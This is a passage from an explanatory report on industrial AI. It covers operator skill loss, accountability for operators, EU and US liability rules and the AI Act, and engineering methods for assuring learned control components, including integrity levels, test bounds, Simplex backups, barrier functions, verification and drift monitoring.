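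There is little direct evidence of how quickly operators lose skills when AI takes over. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* cites an experiment in which students who practised with AI did better during practice than students who had never used it, but 17% worse in an exam without it. These students were still learning, so the result is more relevant to new operators than to experienced ones. At Yokkaichi, the AI took over adjustments that operators had made roughly 96 times a day. An operator who joined later may never have controlled the column through a disturbance. Simulator sessions or scheduled manual shifts could replace some of that practice, though the plant would lose the AI's savings during manual shifts.

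### Running the plant by hand

The last resort is to run the process without its central control system. In its annual survey of industrial security, the cybersecurity training organisation SANS (2026) asked 696 practitioners whether their critical operations could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know.

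Senior security executives were more confident in a separate, smaller survey. Everyone who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office systems, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026) cautions in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack* that the two surveys asked different questions. Still, only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Of the executives' programmes, 58% require plant managers and frontline staff to attend incident drills, while 83% require office IT security staff to attend. Many of the people who would have to run the plant by hand may therefore never have rehearsed it.

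In a 2023 SANS survey, 56% of organisations had a documented plan, tested in exercises, for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The 2026 question set a much higher standard, so the fall to 15% does not mean that manual skills collapsed in three years. The respondents also work in security, so some of the 40% may not know what their operators can do.

If only the AI failed, many plants could return to conventional automation, and the agencies recommend building in that fallback. The 15% figure therefore does not estimate how many plants could manage without AI. The survey matters most for plants whose final safeguard is an operator controlling the process by hand.

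### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Three Mile Island is one of Elish's examples. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned a fault into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their procedures and the control room's design. More than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes. A valve had stuck open, as a similar one had at another plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson from that incident had not reached the operators. The operators did make errors, but "operator error" is a poor explanation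 of the accident because it leaves out these other problems.

In the formaldehyde experiment, one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window on the screen, because both buttons were blue. An earlier version of the display had already caused a similar mistake. A plant's log would record only that the operator had shut the plant down.

Blaming the operator is sometimes fair. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US safety investigators found that the person employed to watch the road had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its test drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had neglected a clear duty, but Uber's safety plan relied on someone watching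 a car that usually needed no help, which people do badly.

### When personal duty helps

Defenders of personal responsibility reply that operators pay less attention if they know nobody will hold them to account. There is some evidence for this. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

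In an earlier study of professional pilots, telling them that they were accountable made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Naming an operator in a procedure may therefore achieve little if the operator does not accept the duty or cannot realistically carry it out, for example because a diagnosis takes two minutes and only 20 seconds are available.

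Another argument for naming an accountable operator is that it makes investigation possible. An operator can explain what the screen showed, which alarms seemed important and why the advice looked reasonable, and a log may contain none of this. But operators who expect punishment have a reason to withhold those details. Even an operator who can explain why they approved a recommendation may not be able to explain why the AI made it.

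In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a useful test for autonomous weapons. The test, which they called tracing, requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. In industry, that person will often not be the operator on shift.

| Situation | What the operator can fairly answer for | What others should answer for |
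|---|---|---|
| AI offers plans for the power grid hours ahead | Choosing a plan and checking it against other information | The quality of the plans and of the data behind them |
| AI adjusts valves within fixed limits while an operator watches | Responding to clear warnings when there is time | The limits, the alarms, the training and whether operators feel free to intervene |
| A disturbance develops in 20 seconds and takes two minutes to diagnose | Following the emergency procedure | The decision to rely on human approval, and the automatic protection |

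To place a real incident in this table, an investigator needs to know what the operator could see and how long they had to act. A record of the approval does not contain that information. A plant that wants its operators to answer for their decisions should also log when each recommendation appeared, which alarms were active and when the operator could no longer prevent the harm.

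## Who is liable in law

Even if an operator had no fair chance to prevent an accident, somebody has to pay the injured person's medical bills, and the law can decide who pays without deciding who deserves blame. British law does this for defective work equipment. In 1959, Britain's highest court rejected a claim by a worker who had lost the sight of an eye when a chip flew off a defective tool, because the employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and had done nothing wrong. Parliament changed the rule with the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. If defective work equipment injures an employee, and a third party was at fault for the defect, the law now treats the employer as negligent too, and the employee doesn't have to identify the third party. Employers must insure against such claims and can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Courts have counted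 a ship and a paving stone as equipment, but it is unclear whether an AI program would qualify.

Most liability depends on fault, so the claimant must show that the defendant was careless. Strict liability applies even if the defendant took every precaution. If several parties are jointly and severally liable, the claimant can collect the full amount from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards.

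### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union (EU) is replacing its 1985 rules on defective products with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law.

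The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a machine in the plant or in the cloud, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

Liability is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public is entitled to expect. To judge this, a court considers how people could foreseeably use the product, how other connected products might affect it, and whether it can keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. For compensation, this largely closes the gap that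 Matthias described. If a learning lift injured a passenger, its maker could not escape liability just because nobody had predicted its behaviour.

Manufacturers have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. An AI vendor might argue that no test could have found a particular learned behaviour. That argument will probably be weak where engineers already know that such systems can behave unexpectedly, but no court has yet ruled on it under the new directive.

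Updates extend a manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after the sale, unless the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer keeps that control while it can still send updates. An update that substantially modifies a product in effect creates a new one. A major update after 9 December could therefore bring older software under the new rules, and it restarts the ten-year period in which people can claim. An integrator that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's consent, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability.

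If a defective component makes a machine unsafe, the component's manufacturer and the machine's manufacturer are jointly and severally liable. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer. A third party's contribution to the accident does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes, but the injured person's own carelessness can.

The directive also lets claimants who present a plausible case ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant records in a form they can understand, with protection for trade secrets. In five situations, the court presumes part of the claimant's case unless the defendant disproves it.

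| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it must provide | The product was defective |
| The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
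| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

In the last situation, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI works, which could help someone who cannot afford an expert to rerun a neural network hundreds of times. However, the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so the claimant may not be able to get important logs if they belong to a cloud host that nobody has sued.

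Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that people use at least partly for private purposes, and the loss of data that they do not use for work. It excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property. A factory therefore cannot use the directive to recover the cost of lost production, a ruined batch or a damaged machine. It has to rely on its contracts or on national laws about fault.

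The European Commission also wanted to make claims based on fault easier. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and withdrew it that October, so these claims still depend on each member state's law.

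### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong, and authorities can fine companies that break them. It does not itself entitle injured people to compensation. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Factories and warehouses are not on this list, although AI in their machines may fall under product rules.

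The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component to components that are meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them by failing. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as improving performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Many disputes are likely to be about that exception, because software that saves steam or balances a grid can still put the equipment into a dangerous state.

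The European Commission has so far taken a narrow view of which AI is high-risk. The draft examples in its *Critical Infrastructure* treat AI that measures water pressure as high-risk, but not AI that forecasts demand for electricity. In one example, a model predicts imbalances on the grid every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead electricity traders and affect the grid's stability, but classes the model as not high-risk because it has no direct link to the potential harm. Many of the failures described earlier spread through such indirect links. The draft guidelines came out before the EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, and the new exception could support a different answer.

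*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out another condition in the draft. The organisation using the AI must be a "critical entity", a status that national authorities assign to providers of essential services. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. At an industrial site, the deployer is usually the operating company.

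| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Document and test the system | Monitor how it works in practice |
| Design it so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people to oversee it |
| Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | Tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents |

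An integrator or operating company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give the new provider technical documents, details of known failure modes and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the licence may be enough. Firms that supply models or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information and access they will give. The Omnibus added breaches of either duty to the offences that can lead to a fine.

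None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The Omnibus moved the date for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products such as lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor has sold even one unit by then, later units with the same design are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

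The delay also affects compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. The AI Act will not require logging for AI in infrastructure until December 2027, so until then a lack of logging cannot trigger the presumption on the basis of the Act. AI used for ordinary purchasing forecasts will remain outside the Act's logging rules even after that.

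AI in machines falls under separate rules. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes manufacturers responsible for assessing and controlling a machine's risks. The Omnibus removed machines from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace accidents, says a manufacturer should in principle no longer need two separate assessments for a machine with an AI safety component.

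### Fault and shares in the United States

In the United States, liability for accidents is mainly a matter of state law. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test for breach in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

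B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose an integrator could test a model update for $20,000, and skipping the test adds a 3% chance of an injury costing $1 million. The expected loss is $30,000, so skipping the test is negligent. Juries rarely do this calculation, and in an AI case the parties would probably argue most about P.

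Product liability in the United States is nominally strict, but many states require a claimant alleging a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence. Courts also have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to go ahead, but other courts may disagree.

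In 1986, the US Supreme Court ruled that a shipping company could not sue a manufacturer in tort, the law of civil wrongs, over a defective turbine that had damaged only itself. The company had to rely on its contract. The case concerned maritime law, but most states have a similar rule, known as the economic loss rule.

Several defendants may share liability, and states divide it differently. Suppose a jury awards an injured worker $1 million, $600,000 for medical bills and lost pay and $400,000 for pain. The jury finds a software vendor 10% at fault, a bankrupt integrator 30% and the worker's employer 60%. The employer is immune because it carries workers' compensation, insurance that pays injured workers without proof of fault and normally prevents them from suing their employer. The table leaves out any workers' compensation benefits already paid.

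| State | Rule | Amount the worker can collect from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | A liable defendant owes the whole loss | $1,000,000 |
| California | A liable defendant owes all the economic loss but only its own share of the rest | $640,000 |
| Texas | A defendant normally owes only its own share unless it is more than 50% at fault | $100,000 |

In Texas, the worker bears the risk that the other parties cannot pay, while in Maryland the vendor bears it, even though the jury found the vendor only slightly at fault. The EU directive is closer to Maryland's rule.

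### An updated forecast and an injured worker

In an invented case, a vendor hosts a demand-forecasting model. In January 2027, it releases an update that mistakes a one-week sales promotion for lasting growth. An integrator has connected the model to a distributor's purchasing agents and capped each order at five times the usual amount. The agents order four times the usual number of metal brackets. The supplier accepts the order and runs its press overnight above the rated speed, and the press crushes a worker's hand. The press also breaks, and the supplier loses two weeks of production. The distributor is left with brackets that it bought for €2 million and cannot sell.

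| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Worker against the supplier or its accident insurer | In Germany and most US states, usually that the injury happened at work; in Britain, for a damages claim, also the employer's negligence or a third party's fault for defective equipment | Good |
| Worker against the maker of the press | That the press was unsafe, for example because it had no automatic stop at excessive speed | Depends on the design |
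| Worker against the vendor or integrator | That the forecasting software was unsafe, or that one of them was careless and could have foreseen such an injury | Poor |
| Supplier against the distributor | That the order was binding | Good for the price, poor for the press and lost production |
| Distributor against the vendor or integrator | That one of them broke a promise in its contract | Fair, but a cap may limit the amount |

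The worker's claim against the vendor is weak because the EU directive judges a product by its safety, not by how well it does its job. A forecast four times too high is a bad one, but the public may not expect any particular level of safety from purchasing software. The vendor could also argue that it supplied information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court decided that the bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. The worker could reasonably answer that this forecast set off orders automatically, without anyone reading it as advice. But the worker would still have to show that the forecast caused the injury, even though the supplier chose to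 accept the order and run the press too fast.

The worker may therefore receive compensation without anyone examining the forecast. An insurer that has paid the worker can sometimes take over the worker's claims against the vendor, but it would face the same obstacles.

The distributor might argue that it never meant to place such a large order. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations model law that makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A model law has no force until a country adopts it, but the exception would matter here. If the distributor had never ordered more than twice the usual amount, a sensible supplier might have phoned to check.

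In a related dispute in 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled against the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine. After a fault at the exchange, a trading firm's program had sold digital currency at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine had reversed the trades. Because the program followed fixed rules, the judges asked what its programmer had known or believed, and found that the programmer had no knowledge of a mistake that would cancel the contracts. This test is harder to apply to a purchasing agent built on a language model, because the person who set it up may not know what it will order. The distributor's safest approach is to agree in advance that a person must confirm orders above a certain size.

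The distributor's claim against its own suppliers depends on what they promised. The vendor could blame the integrator's high cap, and the integrator could blame the update, much as Nike and i2 blamed each other. If the vendor promised only access to a forecasting service, an inaccurate forecast may not break the contract.

### Moving the loss by contract and insurance

Even a successful claim may recover little. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for example at the fees paid over the past year. If the distributor pays €60,000 a year, such a cap would limit it to recovering 3% of its €2 million loss. Courts generally enforce caps between businesses, although many legal systems make exceptions for deliberate or grossly careless conduct.

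Contracts can also move a loss through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's liability. A vendor might require the integrator to pay any claims resulting from its configuration. The indemnity determines who finally pays, but it cannot take away the worker's rights. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes to an injured person.

To help small software makers, the directive lets a manufacturer that builds their software into its product agree not to recover its losses from them if the software proves defective. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly, so the firm still needs insurance. Large vendors may not need this help. Hopkins and colleagues note that a handful of companies dominate the most advanced models and that switching between them can be costly, so a small integrator has little power to negotiate a higher cap on a vendor's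 liability.

Insurance works well when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. It should expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it would pay over $20 million less than once every 500 years. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays $1 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. Common-cause failures can therefore make a risk hard to insure even if each firm is fairly safe. Some insurers are already reducing their exposure. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover.

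### Strict or fault-based liability

One argument for strict liability is that an injured worker has to prove less about the vendor's conduct. To prove carelessness, the worker has to learn which tests the vendor skipped and what they would have shown, and the vendor holds those records. Strict liability also gives a firm a reason to consider running a risky activity less often, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. A firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that remain under a negligence rule, but it pays for them under strict liability.

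However, strict liability can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent harm when several firms share the compensation. The integrator in the earlier example could spend $20,000 on a test that would prevent an expected loss of $30,000. If it expects to bear only a fifth of any compensation, the test saves it $6,000, so it may skip the test. Under a negligence rule, if the integrator were the only careless party, it would face the full $30,000 and have reason to run the test. But this works only if a court can later establish that the test was available and would have caught the fault, which is doubtful when records are spread across several companies.

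Joint liability could encourage firms to check their partners, because each may have to pay for the others' mistakes. A large equipment vendor can demand test results from a small software supplier and choose partners with good insurance, but the supplier has no comparable influence over the cloud company whose model it uses. Reed and colleagues object more generally that placing the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it can neither know nor control. They suggest that regulators leave the main responsibility with the firm using the AI but also give developers and integrators duties that match their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This is a sensible way to divide duties and final costs, but a poor way to decide whom an injured person can claim from, because the person would first have to work out each firm's share.

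On balance, strict and joint liability is easier to justify for physical injuries than for business losses. An injured worker did not choose the AI, could not negotiate with its vendor and may never see the logs. A distributor left with unsold stock because of an AI forecast chose its software and could have asked for a lower order limit, a higher liability cap or its own insurance. Strict liability for all of that stock could bankrupt a small vendor over a forecast that the distributor was free to check. But the distributor has less bargaining power when every available vendor offers the same terms.

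## Assuring a single AI component

Liability rules mostly matter after an injury. Assurance means producing evidence and argument, ideally beforehand, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers know how to do this for valves, relays and ordinary software, but it is harder for a component that learned its behaviour from data. Most of the proposed methods therefore rely at least partly on the equipment around the AI.

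### Safety functions and integrity levels

Functional-safety engineers start with a hazard analysis. In a common version, the hazard and operability study, a team goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen with more flow than intended, no flow or reverse flow. The team then estimates how often each dangerous deviation would occur and how much harm it would do. Engineers first try to design out each hazard, then add protective equipment, and use warnings and instructions for the remaining risk.

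Suppose a storage tank's ordinary controls would let it overflow about once in ten years. The operating company will tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years, so it adds a safety function that shuts the inlet valve when the level gets too high. Engineers call each occasion when the function has to act a "demand". To meet the company's target, the function can fail on at most one demand in 500.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The level of a function that acts at most once a year, like the tank's, depends on its average probability of failure on demand. The level of a function that acts more often or all the time depends on its rate of dangerous failures per hour. The software company itemis lists the range of values for each level.

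| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The tank's function needs SIL 2. These figures cover only random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A mistake in the specification or the software is a systematic fault, which causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. itemis notes that nobody can meaningfully give such a fault a probability, so IEC 61508 also sets rules for how engineers develop the system for each SIL.

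The calculation for the tank also assumes that the ordinary controls and the safety function fail independently. If both read the same level sensor and it sticks at a normal value, the controller will keep filling the tank and the safety function will not react. A shared sensor that sticks once in 100 years could cause an overflow once in 100 years, 50 times as often as the company allowed. Engineers therefore usually give the protection system its own sensor, logic and valve.

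### Why learned components fit badly

With ordinary safety software, engineers can trace each hazard to a written requirement, the requirement to a piece of code, and the code to a test. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, explains why this tracing fails for machine learning. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

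Suppose a camera system must stop a robot when a person comes near. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like, so the engineers supply thousands of labelled images. TR 5469 states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." If the system misses kneeling workers, the engineers can add pictures of them and retrain it. But retraining may change how well it detects everyone else, so they have to test everything again. In ordinary software, they could often add one rule and check it separately.

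The structure of an ordinary program also helps testers choose tests. If the program treats temperatures above 80 °C differently, testers will try 79, 80 and 81. A neural network has no such visible boundaries, and a tiny change in its input can change its output completely.

Test results can also become outdated. The purity model in the earlier example became wrong when the heat exchanger fouled, even though the model itself had not changed. A model that keeps learning in operation gradually moves away from the version the engineers tested. The classification scheme in TR 5469 therefore accepts learning during operation only where the AI has no effect on any safety function.

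### How much testing can prove

Engineers can still treat a learned component as a black box, test it many times and count the failures. If it fails with probability p on each independent test, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

3,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 support a bound of 1 in 10,000. If one test fails, the bound becomes about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, so the team needs roughly 4,700 tests to show 1 in 1,000. The same reasoning works for continuous operation, with hours in place of tests. The table gives the least evidence needed for each band, which is enough to show that a component meets the band's easiest limit.

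| Level | Tests without a failure | Operation without a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

A company could collect those years faster by running many identical units, but few plants are identical. Four years at Yokkaichi without a problem traced to the model would support only the claim that it fails no more than about once every 16 months, while even SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure every 11 years. The controller does not need a SIL because separate interlocks protect the column, but its record could not justify removing those interlocks.

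The formula also requires tests that represent real use. Three thousand readings taken every five minutes cover only about ten days, and if the weather and feedstock barely changed in that time, they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Simulated tests are cheaper, but the Darmstadt heating controller did better in simulation than on the real network. TR 5469 suggests including rare dangers in the tests more often than they occur in real use. The analyst then has to weight the results to recover the true failure rate.

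A change in the process can greatly weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose a component has passed 3,000 tests and the plant then starts using a feedstock that none of the tests included and that will be present in 5% of future demands. In the worst case, the component fails whenever that feedstock is present, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 5.1%. A model update can be even worse, because it may change the response to every input. A team that retrains its model weekly would need 3,000 new tests a week to keep the original bound, unless it could show that most of the old results still applied.

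Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone could not establish the extreme reliability that some safety software needs. Their argument is stronger for neural networks, because engineers have less evidence of other kinds to rely on, such as a readable design.

### Keeping AI out of the safety function

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to let AI run the process but keep it out of the safety system. A warehouse robot might use AI to choose its route while a separate laser scanner cuts power to the wheels whenever something is too close. Michael Bearman takes this position in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). The approach relies on decades of ordinary engineering, and engineers can replace the AI without proving the scanner's reliability again.

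But the AI can affect safety without touching the safety function. Suppose an optimiser keeps the storage tank fuller to save money, and the level becomes dangerous every two years instead of every ten. The safety function still fails on one demand in 500, so an overflow occurs once in 1,000 years, five times as often as the company agreed to tolerate. Engineers therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis when AI takes over, especially if it uses the equipment in unfamiliar ways, as the operators at Yokkaichi noticed.

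Separation also protects only against hazards that someone has identified and that simple devices can detect. A laser scanner may stop a robot for a loose piece of cardboard but miss a hand above its beam. No safety function would have reacted to the false purity reading, because a batch below specification does not physically endanger the plant.

### A simple controller that takes over

In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complicated controller, which can be an AI, runs the machine while it stays within a safe region. If the machine is about to leave that region, a simple monitor hands control to a simple backup controller. Engineers need to verify only that the backup can recover from anywhere inside the region, and do not have to prove anything about the AI.

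The tank's boundary depends on how far the level can rise before the inlet valve closes. The level can rise by at most 0.5 percentage points per second, the monitor checks it every second, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close. The level could therefore rise for 21 seconds after reaching the boundary and gain 10.5 points, so the backup must take over at 89.5% or lower. The company loses the use of the top tenth of the tank, but the AI can no longer make the tank overflow, however badly it behaves below that level.

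The monitor works only if the engineers have described the plant correctly. If the company later installs a pump that fills the tank twice as fast, the level will rise 21 percentage points before the valve closes, and a boundary at 89.5% will be too high. The monitor also has to read a sensor that the AI cannot corrupt.

Sha (2001) cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. This is good evidence that the architecture is practical in a demanding industry, although neither controller learned from data. The architecture also depends on an adequate backup. Stopping is an adequate backup for an AI that fills a tank, but not for one that runs a power grid, which must keep supplying electricity while engineers investigate the AI.

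### Limits on outputs

A limit leaves the AI in charge but blocks some of its commands. The fixed rules at Yokkaichi and the spending caps on ordering agents are examples. Limits are cheap, easy to test and effective against a single wildly wrong command. But ISO and IEC warn in TR 5469 that if limits are too tight, the AI can do little more than follow them, and the plant loses the benefit of installing it.

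Fixed limits can also allow many small errors to add up. If the permitted valve positions let slightly more liquid into the tank than out, by 0.01 points per second, a half-full tank will overflow in 83 minutes without a single forbidden command. A control barrier function deals with this by tightening the limit as danger approaches. Let h be the distance to the unsafe state, here 100 minus the level in per cent. The AI may choose any action that satisfies

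dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that sets how cautious the limit is. With α = 0.02 per second, the level may rise by 1 point per second when the tank is half full, by 0.2 when it is 90% full, and not at all at 100%. In theory, the tank never overflows.

The guarantee holds only if the equipment can carry out the required action in time. A valve that needs 20 seconds to close cannot follow a limit that tightens every second, so the engineers would have to include the delay in the calculation. That is easy for a tank, but finding a safe region for a chemical reactor with dozens of interacting variables is difficult, and the result is typically conservative, so the limits are again too tight.

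### Proofs about networks and control code

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case in a defined range, whereas testing checks only a sample. Many neural networks consist of units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. For each combination of units at zero, the rest of the network is a set of linear equations, and a verification program can calculate whether any input in the range produces a forbidden output. This is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each additional unit.

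In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied this method to 45 networks from a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 such units, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but the program could rule out most without checking each one. The program proved some properties, found violations of others and ran out of time on a few. Faster methods calculate a range for each unit instead, but these ranges can be wider than the true ones. For example, if two units both vary from 0 to 1 and always move together, their difference is always 0, but a method that treats them separately gives a range of −1 to 1.

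Such a proof can be valuable for a small valve controller with a few inputs. TR 5469 describes extending it to large, mixed networks as an open challenge. The proof also covers only the property someone specified. Engineers could have proved that small temperature changes cause only small changes in the purity model's reading, and the reading would still have been half a point too high after the exchanger fouled.

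AI-written control code is easier to verify because the finished program follows fixed logic. Liu and colleagues suggest translating each program into a timed automaton, a model made of states, transitions and clocks. A checker can then establish whether the program can reach a forbidden state or miss a deadline. For a press, a forbidden state might be "the guard is open and the ram is moving". If the checker finds a way to reach that state, it produces an example, which the language model can use to correct the program.

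LLM4PLC, a system that Mohamad Fakih and colleagues presented in 2024, combined a language model with a compiler and a checker of this kind. It raised the share of successfully generated programs from 47% to 72%. Those figures come from much older models and probably understate what is possible now. With any model, a program that fails the check can be kept off the machine, so the model's errors delay the work without reducing safety.

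A program can pass the check even if a requirement is wrong or missing. If the same language model writes both the program and the requirements, it may leave the same hazard out of both, and the proof will succeed. A person who took part in the hazard analysis should therefore approve the requirements. The checker also needs to run again after every change, including each rewrite under Liu and colleagues' plan to rewrite control programs whenever production needs change. Large programs can be too complex to check, since 40 on/off inputs alone have about a trillion combinations.

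### Drift monitoring and fallback

All the evidence so far concerns the component as it was when it was checked. A drift monitor checks for signs that conditions have changed since then. It can compare new inputs with the training data, or the model's outputs with an independent measurement. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and to cover the AI's new failure modes in their existing safety procedures.

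Checking each input separately can miss a temperature and a pressure that are both normal but never appeared together in the training data. A plant also cannot rely on the model's own confidence, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for cars that would detect such errors and put the vehicle into a safe state. The safety argument would then depend on the monitor, so engineers would need strong evidence of how many failures it catches.

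In the purity example, suppose independent laboratory results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the model reads 0.5 points too high. An alarm that triggers when the model exceeds the laboratory result by three standard deviations, or 0.9 points, has only a 9% chance of catching the error from one sample. The average of nine samples has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so engineers can set the alarm at 0.3 points and catch the error 98% of the time. At one sample a week, however, this takes nine weeks. Drift monitoring therefore suits slow changes, and a plant needs other protection against sudden ones.

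False alarms also limit monitoring. A monitor that checks every five minutes and is wrong once in 1,000 checks will raise about 105 false alarms a year. If real drift occurs once a year, staff will soon expect every alarm to be false. This is why the agencies tell operating companies to compare how often a system produces false positives with how often it produces true ones.

Finally, conventional controllers can serve as the fallback only if they can do the job. At Yokkaichi they had not managed it, so the fallback there may be a person, who will need to stay in practice.

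### Safety arguments for machine learning

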